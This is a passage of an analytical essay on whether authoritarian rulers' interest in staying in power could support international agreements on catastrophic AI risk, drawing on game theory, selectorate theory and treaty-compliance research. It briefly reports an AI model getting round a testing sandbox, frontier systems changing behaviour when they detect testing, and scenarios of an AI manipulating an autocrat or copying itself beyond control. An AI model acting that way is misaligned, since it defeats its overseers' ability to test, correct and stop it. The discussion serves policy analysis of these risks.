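# Whether Authoritarian States' Interest in Predictability Can Anchor Cooperation on Catastrophic AI Risk

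## The claim and what would have to be true

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control over events. More than one country can build such systems, so most plans for reducing the risk include some agreement among states. At least one state it would have to cover, China, has rulers who answer to no electorate. Since 2023, some have argued that such rulers have an unusually strong selfish reason to restrain AI and that other states can build agreements on this self-interest, though many people see the need to involve such rulers as a reason for pessimism.

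The strongest version of the argument starts from the fact that an authoritarian ruler stays in power by rewarding, watching and frightening the people who might remove him. None of those methods works on a machine that nobody can switch off. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that even the harshest techniques of such states cannot force an autonomous AI agent to confess or comply, and that AI will therefore make these regimes less secure in the long run. The ruler therefore wants AI to stay predictable even if he is neither benevolent nor trusting of foreigners, and he would want this even if he had no rival, as the physicist Max Tegmark has argued of China. He can also act on this interest, since no opposition party or independent court can stop him from ordering a company to halt its work. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a more general argument in Shanghai in 2025, reported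 in Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, that all countries want to stop AI taking over from people and that any country with a good method would gladly share it.

### Musk's story

The best-known source of the argument is Elon Musk's own account of his trip to China. Musk, who runs Tesla, spent three days there at the end of May 2023. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) lists meetings with the ministers for commerce and technology and with the Communist Party's secretary in Shanghai. It also lists a visit to Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, which Reuters reported but neither side had announced. In his first comments after the trip, Musk said officials had told him about AI regulations they were planning (The Manila Times, 2023).

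Musk gave a fuller version in July, in a live audio discussion on Twitter with two members of the US Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. Butts reports in *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'* that Musk said he had warned senior Chinese leaders that a "digital superintelligence" could usurp the Party's power. By superintelligence he meant an AI smarter than any human at anything. He thought the leaders had taken the warning seriously. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* quotes him as saying, "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence." At a meeting in the US Senate that September, he again described raising the subject with Chinese officials (Fortune, 2023).

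All of this is Musk's own account. According to Edgerton, Musk conceded during the July discussion that he has "some vested interests in China"; Tesla has a factory in Shanghai. Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, doubted the conclusion even if the story was true. He expected the warning would not slow China's AI work and that Xi Jinping, China's leader, would use the technology to cement "totalitarian control".

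The story also became more dramatic when retold. In a CNBC interview preserved in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), Tegmark said that the officials reacted very strongly and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. CNBC asked China's foreign ministry about the anecdote and got no immediate comment. The dates don't support Tegmark's account. He put the meeting in early 2023, but Musk's trip was at the end of May, and a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the draft rules on generative AI to April. The final rules, issued in July, were softer than the draft, so they are not evidence that Musk's warning influenced anyone.

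So the anecdote is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders believe. Its reasoning could still be right, but testing it requires defining some terms.

### Terms

A state is authoritarian if its citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Geddes, Wright and Frantz use nearly the same test in *How Dictatorships Work*, and by their count such governments rule roughly 40 percent of the world's nations. Political scientists usually sort them by who can restrain the leader. In a party-based regime, such as China or Vietnam, the ruling party's elite can constrain or remove him, though how far China's elite can still check Xi is an open question. In a personalist regime, such as Libya under Muammar Qaddafi, one man controls appointments and the use of force, and no institution can reliably check him. Other regimes are ruled by a group of military officers, as Argentina was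 from 1976 to 1983, or by a royal family, as Saudi Arabia is.

Every such leader has a winning coalition, the people whose support he needs to stay in power. They may be a few dozen party bosses or a handful of generals, and their interests can differ from his. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, found that only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also brought down the regime. A party can therefore expect to outlive its leader, and "a threat to their rule" may mean a threat to one man's tenure or to an organisation that plans to govern for decades. A danger ten years away should matter more to the organisation than to the leader.

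Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is an American example from 2026. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched that July, comes close to it in capability.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. In a discussion that Pekingnology published, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said this could happen if people hand decisions over to AI, or if they can no longer tell whether, when and how to step in. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) recounts a minor precursor from August 2026, when Kimi K3 got round the sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Escaping a sandbox is not loss of control as long as the testers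 can still shut the model down.

A pause power is a government's legal authority to stop the training, internal use or release of an AI system. China already requires AI services for the public to pass a security review and register before launch (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). That gives officials control over release, but it does not by itself let them halt a training run or stop a company from using an unreleased model for its own research.

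Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or face punishment for harm that one's AI system causes. If a company's AI agent broke into a hospital's records and destroyed them, liability would require the company to compensate the hospital. Samm Sacks, a China specialist who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, that participants discussed whether agents themselves might hold legal status and liability, in which case the hospital might have nobody to collect from.

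### Three kinds of predictability

Predictability is a ruler's ability to foresee behaviour, and the argument easily shifts between the behaviour of AI systems, the population and rival states.

Xi told the Shanghai conference that governments must refine measures "to forestall loss of control", by which he meant loss of control over AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the line. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina collection, calls it his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She also warns that "controllability", a stock word in Chinese AI policy, can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A promise of controllable AI in a Chinese document may therefore have nothing to do with preventing AI from escaping human control.

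Two months later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks and put the threat to "political security" at the top. He attributed that threat to people, and wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI to fabricate political rumours cheaply and in bulk. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in Singapore's Straits Times, likewise argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that AI helps people tear society apart, rather than that rogue agents kill everyone.

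Rival governments sometimes cooperate on dangerous technology to learn what the other side will do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists reducing uncertainty and the risk of accidental escalation among the usual motives. It also cites the November 2024 agreement between the United States and China to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

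A ruler who gains one of these may lose another. For example, if a police ministry lets AI agents decide whom to watch and detain, the population becomes easier to predict, but the ministry has taken the first of Zeng's routes to losing control of AI.

A state that restrains its AI can become less sure of its rivals. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability that endangers China's infrastructure, and a government with that fear has a reason to develop AI faster. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that Beijing warned about AI and political stability even as it dismissed American appeals to slow down.

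Secrecy helps a state keep control at home but makes it harder to learn what its rivals are doing. Some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek have reportedly had to surrender their passports because they may know state secrets, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Such measures keep people and information inside the country, but they also leave foreign governments uncertain about China's AI work and so give them less reason to let China see inside their own laboratories.

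### Four steps

For the argument to support an international agreement, four things would have to be true.

1. Rulers see loss of control as a threat to their own rule.
2. They therefore create pause powers and make developers liable for harm.
3. They use these against their own leading developers when doing so is costly.
4. Other states can observe this and rely on it.

Each step depends on the ones before it. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 41 percent chance.

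It is harder than the quotations suggest to establish whether rulers see the threat at all. The AI safety framework that China's cyberspace regulator oversaw in 2024 said that future AI might replicate itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the article does not call for slowing down. Both texts describe a danger to humanity, while Chen's essay describes a danger to the regime from people who misuse AI. Musk's inference that a runaway system would displace the Party in particular combines two worries that these texts treat separately.

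Fear need not lead a state to pause AI development, either. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC in 2024 that she would not count on China to limit its AI capabilities out of fear for Party rule, because people had made similar predictions about the internet that all proved false. She expected China to protect Party rule by restricting what AI may do at home, while still trying to dominate the most advanced AI.

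The Chinese state has shown that it can hurt its own leading companies. Between 2020 and 2022 it suspended the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after its American listing. Actions like these can work as costly signals, which are acts a government would avoid if it did not mean what it says. But none of these cases concerned a dangerous AI system, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, the leadership believed at the time that strict regulation would not hold back Chinese technology. Halting the country's best AI model while an American rival kept developing its own would be a much harder test of the state's willingness to act.

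Even a government that passed it would have to let others see that it had. According to *How Dictatorships Work*, dictatorships often decide in secret, publish less about themselves than democracies do, and may falsify what they publish. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that countries may sign AI safety agreements but secretly continue development through classified programmes or private companies, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that early agreements against secrecy may be critical for that reason. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, therefore matters as much as motive. If rulers restrained their developers but nobody abroad could confirm it, the world would be safer, but other states would still have no basis for a treaty.

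China is the main case for all four steps because it is the only authoritarian state near the AI frontier. Other authoritarian rulers may fear runaway AI just as much, but they have no frontier developer to halt.

### Why the interest has to last

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, safety cooperation requires commitment over years or decades. A state's interest can be sincere and still not last that long. For example, a state that is behind has reason to want everyone to pause so that it can catch up, but it loses that reason once it has caught up.

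Chinese policy gives reason for concern about growth as well as rank. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leadership has cycled since 2017 between tightening control over AI when it feels technologically strong and loosening control when it feels vulnerable.

| Period | How the leadership saw China's AI | Economy | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up with the US | Growth around 6.5% | Minimal |
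| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Strict |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Looser |
| From early 2025 (as of July 2025) | At the frontier, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Early signs of tightening |

In Carnegie's account, technological confidence and growth moved together until 2025. The earliest period fits that poorly, since growth was healthy, China thought itself behind, and regulation stayed light. Technological standing may therefore matter more than growth, though four periods are too few to be sure. The April 2023 draft shows how concern about falling behind can loosen regulation. It required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars objected, companies including Baidu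 lobbied, and regulators gave way within three months. An article by a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," summed up the new mood.

Most of the controls that tightened and loosened in those years applied to content and companies, so an interest in restraining uncontrollable machines might follow a different course. The little evidence available suggests a similar one. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observes in the DigiChina collection that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, and that their rhetoric became more forward-leaning as the models approached the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Because the concern grew as the models caught up, it is at least not a lagging country's interest in making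 others stop. But if concern depends on confidence, a shortage of advanced chips or another American breakthrough on the scale of ChatGPT could weaken both in the middle of an agreement.

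## What a ruler gains and loses by holding back

How firmly a ruler holds to restraint depends on what he thinks he could gain by racing and what he fears he could lose. Max Tegmark argues that he could gain nothing. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) criticizes a proposal that democracies should build a lead in AI and then bargain from strength. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one wins. He considers the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, a suicide race because he expects somebody to build AGI before anybody knows how to control it.

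If Tegmark is right, no government needs a treaty to make it stop pursuing AGI, so his plan begins with each country writing AI safety standards for its own protection, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Regulators expect the maker of a jet engine to state its failure rate, currently below 0.0001 percent an hour. An AI developer would have to supply a comparable number, and nobody can do that for AGI. AGI would therefore be delayed, while more limited systems that people can control went ahead. Countries would coordinate afterwards, because regulators who already have standards find it useful to align them, and because the United States and China would then both want to stop companies from moving to countries with weak rules. Davies, in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, quotes Tegmark as saying that Americans should adopt such standards "not to appease China, but simply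 for their own purposes".

In Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, he says of China's government that "they like their power" and asks why it would let a Chinese company build something that took that power away. In the discussion under his essay, he wrote that it is a mistake to think the US or China would abstain from building AGI only because of an agreement. He thinks neither has abstained so far because their leaders have not yet understood the payoffs.

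One commenter there replied that some leaders would accept a chance of runaway AGI to keep the other side from taking over. Such a government could also impose safety standards on consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for its military. The objection is strong if leaders put the danger at one in twenty, but it has no force if everyone knows that AGI will almost certainly escape control, since then nobody gains by building it. Tegmark's conclusion therefore depends on how likely AGI is to escape control, and on rulers sharing his estimate.

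### A subordinate more powerful than the ruler

Tegmark's argument applies to any government. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari offers a reason for authoritarian rulers in particular to be afraid. He argues that autocrats' greatest fear has always been a subordinate who becomes more powerful than they are. Generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no democratic revolution ever toppled one. A dictator who brings a very capable AI into his government takes on a subordinate that could become more powerful than he is.

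Harari also argues that in a dictatorship, information flows to one centre, where one person decides, so whoever controls that person controls the state. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI which had learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies, but it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual" to take control of an authoritarian state. A Deccan Herald review of his book *Nexus* raises the related danger that a surveillance system powerful enough to make resistance impossible could also act against the autocrat who built it.

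Harari acknowledges that AI might instead help a centralised system. Soviet planners failed partly because the people at the centre could not process all the information that reached them, and AI might remove that handicap. He doubts this would end well, because a centralised system has no means of correcting the AI's mistakes. But a ruler could easily find the possible benefit more persuasive than the warning.

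The argument fits personalist regimes best. Where a party's elite can still check the leader, an AI would have to deceive more people, though far fewer than in Washington. The Roman comparison also complicates the argument, because emperors knew that generals were dangerous but kept appointing them because they needed armies. To limit the danger, they split up commands and had officials spy on one another. A modern ruler might likewise keep using AI but take precautions, for example by having one system watch another.

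A ruler could also respond to Harari's warning without slowing frontier AI. Manipulation is a danger where an AI advises him or runs his security services, but he can keep AI out of those roles and still let companies train more capable models. Harari calls a single computer taking over the world "extremely unlikely" and is more afraid of surveillance empires. Harari's argument gives a ruler good reason to be careful about where he uses AI, but less reason to halt its development.

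*Algorithmic A-Legality*, by the legal scholar Scott Veitch, explains why the emperors' methods might fail on machines. An AI agent is immune to punishment, can only simulate loyalty, honour and willingness to sacrifice, and can move across borders faster than any police force. Veitch also warns that if AI produces growth by replacing workers, a regime that justifies itself by growth will face many redundant and resentful citizens just as it comes to depend on systems it cannot discipline. Testing a machine's loyalty may not help much either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly.

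Even if a ruler cannot frighten an AI agent, he can still delete it as long as it runs only on computers his own people guard. Veitch's points about punishment and borders therefore matter mainly once an agent can copy itself elsewhere, and by then control has already begun to fail. Veitch also thinks democracies are just as exposed, so his article gives authoritarian rulers a reason to worry that applies equally to democratic leaders.

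Veitch's wider thesis is that law cannot restrain autonomous AI. Pause powers could still work if he is right, because they apply to the developer, which has offices, bank accounts and executives whom the state can threaten in the ordinary way. A ruler convinced by Veitch should want to use those powers early.

### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can show how these fears and temptations combine. Suppose a ruler has one rival state and cares only about staying in power over some fixed period. If no AI escapes control, his chance of keeping power is 96 percent when both states pause and 97 percent when both race. It is 99 percent if he races alone, because only he gets the growth and the weapons, and 90 percent if he pauses alone. Each state that races also adds an independent probability p that an AI escapes and ends his rule.

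His overall chance is the relevant figure multiplied by (1 − p) once for each state that is racing. If both states race and p is 5 percent, for example, his chance is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 87.5 percent.

| Ruler's chance of keeping power (illustrative) | p = 2% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| He races, rival pauses | 97.0% | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| He pauses, rival races | 88.2% | 85.5% | 81.0% |
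| Both race | 93.2% | 87.5% | 78.6% |

If the rival pauses, the ruler does better by racing when p is below about 3 percent (0.99 × (1 − p) > 0.96). If the rival races, that threshold rises to about 7 percent (0.97 × (1 − p) > 0.90).

At 2 percent, the ruler races whatever the rival does. A rival in the same position does the same, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up at 93.2 percent when they could have had 96 if both had paused. At 5 percent, he does best by matching the rival's choice, which makes the game a stag hunt. At 10 percent, he pauses even if the rival races.

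Tegmark's claim that neither side needs an agreement describes the last column. Even there, an agreement would help the ruler a lot, because the rival pausing raises the ruler's chance from 81 to 96 percent.

When p is between the two thresholds, the ruler pauses only if he thinks the rival is likely enough to pause too. The likelihood he requires falls quickly as p rises. When p is 4 percent, he must see at least a 76 percent chance that the rival will pause. He needs 51 percent when p is 5 percent, and 27 percent when p is 6 percent.

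The rival's beliefs matter as well. If the ruler puts p at 5 percent and the rival's leaders put it at 2, they will race, and once he realises this he will race too. If they put it at 10, they will pause whatever he does, and he can safely follow. The outcome therefore depends on both his own estimate of p and his assurance about what the rival will do. That assurance might come from verification or from a public promise that the rival's leaders would be punished politically for breaking.

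### Why a secure ruler has little to win

The thresholds are low because the ruler in the example wants only one thing and already nearly has it. A paper on using computer chips to enforce agreements, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), gives a condition that makes this clear. It sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1, and the value of both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. The agreement is stable when

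U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

where U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) the chance of catastrophe and P(W|D) the chance that whoever defects first will win. If a defector is certain to win, the condition holds only when P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W).

For a state that values victory at four times the status quo, that means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. For the ruler in the example, racing alone without an accident is worth only 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03 times the status quo, and the same formula gives 3 percent. This supports the idea that authoritarian rulers could be good partners, because a ruler whose main goal is to keep his office shouldn't take large risks for a small improvement in his odds of keeping it.

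This reasoning doesn't cover rulers who also want regional dominance or a place in history, or those who are already in trouble. A ruler might have a 70 percent chance of surviving if both sides paused, and a 95 percent chance if he raced while his rival paused and no accident occurred. He would then race at any accident risk up to about 26 percent. A regime that feels threatened for other reasons, such as a failing economy, therefore has the least interest in restraint.

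*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state may be ahead. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and the paper examines how bad that catastrophe must be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, before pausing makes sense. If the winner gets everything and two equally capable states are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. A state pauses alone only when catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad.

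This changes considerably when one state is ahead. If the leading state would win 88 percent of the time when both pause, it prefers to match its rival's pause however mild the catastrophe. The state behind will match a pause only if catastrophe is at least about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is only twice as bad, the leading state pauses and the other races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If China is behind, its rulers would need to fear loss of control more than the Americans do for a mutual pause to hold.

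Whether they do is the hardest thing to find out. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see runaway AI as costly, but their evidence is mostly Western and includes open letters, American opinion polls, an order by President Biden and a British summit. They also cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes. A ruler who shared that view might put the risk above the example's 7 percent threshold, although the survey covered AI in general and the threshold applies to the risk that one country's programme adds during his rule.

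### If the race has already begun

Some theorists think the size of the danger doesn't affect when states deploy AGI. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models states that must decide when to deploy while a rival is already racing towards AGI. A catastrophe would ruin everyone whoever caused it, so the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a state compares deploying with waiting. States then deploy as early as they would if there were no danger, and a worse catastrophe only means that more of their deployments have a negative expected payoff. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region".

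In the worked example, when the rival races, its AI threatens the ruler equally whether he races or not, so that risk doesn't affect his choice. Only the danger added by his own programme gives him a reason to hold back. If his programme added none, because the rival was about to finish anyway, he would compare 97 percent with 90 percent and race however large p was. He would then never pause alone, but he might join a pause if the rival agreed to one.

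Tan's result depends on assuming that coming second is worth almost nothing and that the rival will accelerate regardless. Tan contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race starts and mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

Which model fits China depends on whether it is racing to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, because they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race and China doesn't talk in public as if it were racing. They warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. The reported travel limits on DeepSeek employees are a small sign that secrecy and controls are increasing, but if Rendall and colleagues are right, there is still time for the kind of choice the RAND model describes.

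Tan also shows that caution would return if whoever deploys bore a loss that nobody else did. His two remedies are to make the deployer liable for the harm and to share the winnings. An authoritarian ruler may already face such a loss. If an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would reach Chinese ministries and police networks first, the Party would suffer harm that its rivals would not. Fear of that harm to the regime can therefore restrain a ruler in a race, even though fear for humanity would not.

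### What he thinks he can control

All of this assumes that the ruler takes the risk from his own AI seriously. Suppose he thinks his own engineers are careful and puts the risk from their AI at 1 percent, but puts the risk from the rival's at 10 percent. He then races whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, his chance is 98 percent if he races and 96 percent if he holds back. If the rival races, the figures are about 86 and 81 percent. He could sincerely warn about uncontrolled American AI in a speech and still have no reason to slow his own companies down.

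Such confidence would not be unusual. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no concrete experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Others may see the danger and accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind, in the spirit of the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red".

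A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggests that a government may believe it can build a dangerous system in a sealed laboratory, study it there and decide later whether to use it. Telling such a government that the system is dangerous makes it want the system more, unless the government also comes to believe that the system would escape.

The best reply to the confident ruler is evidence about his own country's systems. The Kimi K3 sandbox escape should count for more in Beijing than American incidents do, because it bears on the risk from China's own systems, which is the only one Chinese leaders can reduce by pausing. But such news may not reach them in time. If Harari is right that centralised systems are bad at correcting mistakes made at the centre, the rulers with most reason to fear losing control may be the last to learn that they are losing it.

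### Dangers beyond his time in office

A ruler may also care little about what happens after he is gone, which could matter for Xi, who turned 73 in 2026. Suppose the true risk from a ruler's own programme is 10 percent, but only two fifths of it falls within his remaining years. If he ignores the rest, he will act as if p were 4 percent and will want strong assurance about the rival before holding back. If only a quarter of the risk falls within his remaining years, he will act as if p were 2.5 percent and race.

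Tan cites work by Growiec and Prettner, who find that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and invest less in reducing it.

The objection depends on the ruler getting the benefits of racing now and leaving the danger to his successors. If the decisive economic and military gains are also years away, he will discount those too, so discounting may have little effect on his choice. If dangerous systems arrive soon, he will still be in office to face them.

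A ruling party that expects to outlive its leader would count the whole 10 percent and pause even if no one else did. So in a party-based regime, the elite around the leader may have the steadiest interest in restraint, but that interest will matter only to the extent that they can still influence him.

### Small coalitions and public goods

Selectorate theory seems at first to predict that authoritarian rulers will be the worst possible partners. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out the theory. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and he draws his winning coalition from it. He can spend money on private goods, which go only to the coalition, or on public goods, which everyone enjoys. If he has $100 million, he can give $1 million to each member of a coalition of 100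 people, but only $2 to each member of a coalition of 50 million, so with the larger coalition he would do better to build roads. Leaders with small coalitions therefore supply too few public goods.

Preventing a global catastrophe is a nearly pure public good, since it benefits even foreigners who contribute nothing. Leaders neglect public goods because most of the benefit goes to people whose support they don't need. But a loss of control over AI that ended the regime would directly harm the ruler and his coalition, so he would act to protect himself and them, and everyone else would be protected too. The theory also assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, which is the motive Tegmark attributes to the Chinese government.

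A ruler will probably restrain AI only as far as his own safety requires. He has a strong reason to stop a system that might seize the state, but much less reason to stop one that might cause a disaster abroad or ruin thousands of ordinary people while leaving the regime intact. Other governments may care most about the second kind of danger. An agreement that relies on his self-interest would therefore have to focus on loss of control, or offer him something in return for covering other dangers.

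A ruler who agrees to a pause also loses support if members of his coalition profit from AI companies or rely on AI to police the population. But according to selectorate theory, when the coalition is small and the selectorate is large, the leader can easily replace his supporters, and they know they might lose their places under a new leader. They will therefore accept losses that a handful of generals of equal rank would not accept from one of their number. This dependence lets the ruler impose a pause on his supporters, but it also means they could do little to stop him from ending it.

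## Whether authoritarian states keep the agreements they sign

A ruler who holds back on AI because he fears losing control of it may change his mind in five years if the fear has faded or the potential gains have grown. An agreement helps other states only if it outlasts such changes of mind, so he has to face consequences for breaking it. Foreign governments can impose some of these consequences, and much of the research on treaties and regimes examines whether anyone in his own country can too.

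### Who can punish a ruler for breaking his word

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon popularised the idea of audience costs, the domestic penalties a leader faces for breaking a public threat or promise. He was writing about military crises. If people at home will punish a leader for looking weak when he backs down from a threat of war, his rival has reason to believe the threat. The same reasoning extends to treaties. Chiba and Johnson describe the electoral version, in which citizens who care about their country's reputation are less likely to re-elect a leader who violates its commitments. On this view, a ruler without voters can promise anything because nobody will punish him for breaking the promise.

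Fearon's list of possible audiences included politburos and rival ministers, but most later scholars assumed that democracies had the advantage. Jessica Weeks challenged this assumption in 2008. She argued that a leader faces audience costs only if a group can remove him, the group would think worse of him for backing down than for never having made the threat, and foreigners can see that the group is a danger to him. A party elite can meet all three conditions. The plotters who removed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 could prepare in secret because the KGB did not answer to him alone, and nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards. North Korea's Kim Il Sung, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo.

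Weeks tested this on a data set of military threats and uses of force between states, looking mainly at the years 1946 to 1999. She measured whether the target of a threat responded with military action, since targets should resist less often if they believe the threat. Earlier studies had grouped all autocracies together and found that targets resisted them more often than they resisted democracies. Weeks separated them by type, using Barbara Geddes's classification of regimes, and controlled for military power, distance, alliances and what the dispute was about.

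The democratic advantage mostly disappeared. Targets resisted democracies, single-party regimes and monarchies run by a whole ruling family about 27 percent of the time, compared with estimates of 37 percent for military regimes, 44 percent for new democracies and 48 percent for personalist regimes. The margins of error are wide, and among stable autocracies only the personalist ones differed clearly from democracies. Leaving out China, the Soviet Union and other countries with many disputes did not change the result.

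This is good evidence that foreigners take a party-based regime's threats about as seriously as a democracy's, but it bears less directly on an AI agreement. Colleagues punish a leader who publicly retreats from a threat because he has damaged the country's credibility or shown himself incompetent. If he secretly breaks a limit on AI training, they have neither reason to punish him until somebody finds out. They may even approve, since the cheating gives their country an advantage. Audience costs can therefore support an AI agreement only if breaches are likely to be discovered, which depends on verification.

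Audience costs can also make a leader more aggressive. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* fits a model to monthly records of disputes from 1993 to 2007. It estimates that in 81 percent of the pairings studied, raising a country's audience costs makes it more likely to start disputes, because a country that cannot easily back down gains from standing firm. A Chinese leader who had publicly promised to win the AI race might find that promise as hard to abandon as a promise to slow down.

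### Signing and complying

Olga Chyzh's *Can you trust a dictator* (2014) analysed signing treaties and complying with them as linked decisions, because each affects how the other looks in the data. A cautious government may refuse every agreement it expects to break, so its excellent compliance record will partly reflect the agreements it turned down. Governments also consider who their partner is, and may sign an agreement they would keep with one state and break with another.

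Chyzh's main finding concerns "bossism", her term for a personalist regime that rules through a party. In *Checks and Balances*, Williams explains a closely related scheme from Weeks (2012), which sorts autocracies by whether an elite can constrain the leader and whether civilians or soldiers rule.

| | Elite can constrain the leader | Power concentrated in the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian rule | Machine | Boss |
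| Military rule | Junta | Strongman |

A boss may lead a large, disciplined party, but the party works for him and cannot check him. A machine is what earlier sections called a party-based regime.

Chyzh found that bosses are more likely than democracies to enter international agreements and less likely to comply with them, a result she describes as "remarkably robust". Other autocracies differed from democracies slightly or not at all. She also found that every type of regime is more likely to sign an agreement with a boss than with a democracy, and less likely to comply with it.

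Kovac, Dothan and Spruk (2026) argue in *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium* that democracies tend to comply with international law when dealing with one another, and that compliance is much less likely when either side is an autocracy. Chyzh, however, finds that ordinary party-based regimes comply about as well as democracies. Some of the disagreement may come from treating autocracies as one group. If half of them kept 80 percent of their agreements and the other half kept 50 percent, the average of 65 percent would describe neither half. Both studies find that a state's compliance depends partly on who its partner is, but the behavior of ordinary party-based regimes remains in dispute.

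Alexandros Tokhi's *When Do Dictators Comply with International Security Treaties?* (2014) compares Middle Eastern states' compliance with the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Autocracies whose rulers had faced institutional limits for at least 35 years had a 70 percent predicted probability of complying with the chemical and biological treaties, compared with 46 percent where rulers faced few limits. The gap was wider for the nuclear treaty. Compliance also rose when more political factions had a say in policy and when groups that depend on foreign trade were larger. Tokhi uses these findings to explain why Iran's nuclear cooperation has come and gone with the factions in charge.

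Tokhi's sample is small because it covers only one region, but his results held when he controlled for power and outside threats, and they concern treaties under which states give up weapons. The results also suggest that a Chinese leader might keep an AI agreement if an elite had a real say in policy and if companies would lose foreign business should the agreement collapse. China's AI companies fit that second condition poorly if their main foreign concern is American export controls that an AI agreement would leave in place.

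A formal institution may not limit a ruler in practice. Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth (2014) tested the theory that dictators set up legislatures to limit their own power and so reassure investors. When Jensen asked investors and political-risk insurers about these legislatures, most reacted with surprise or laughter. In a survey the three ran with a World Bank agency, 38 percent of respondents thought such legislatures raised the risk of the state seizing their property, and 1 percent thought they lowered it. The three also found no protective effect in their statistical analysis of insurance ratings. Legislatures with several parties did seem to protect investors from dishonest company managers, but not from the ruler. A Chinese law allowing the legislature to review an AI agreement would deserve similar suspicion until the legislature had refused the leader something.

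### Which autocracies cooperate, and on what

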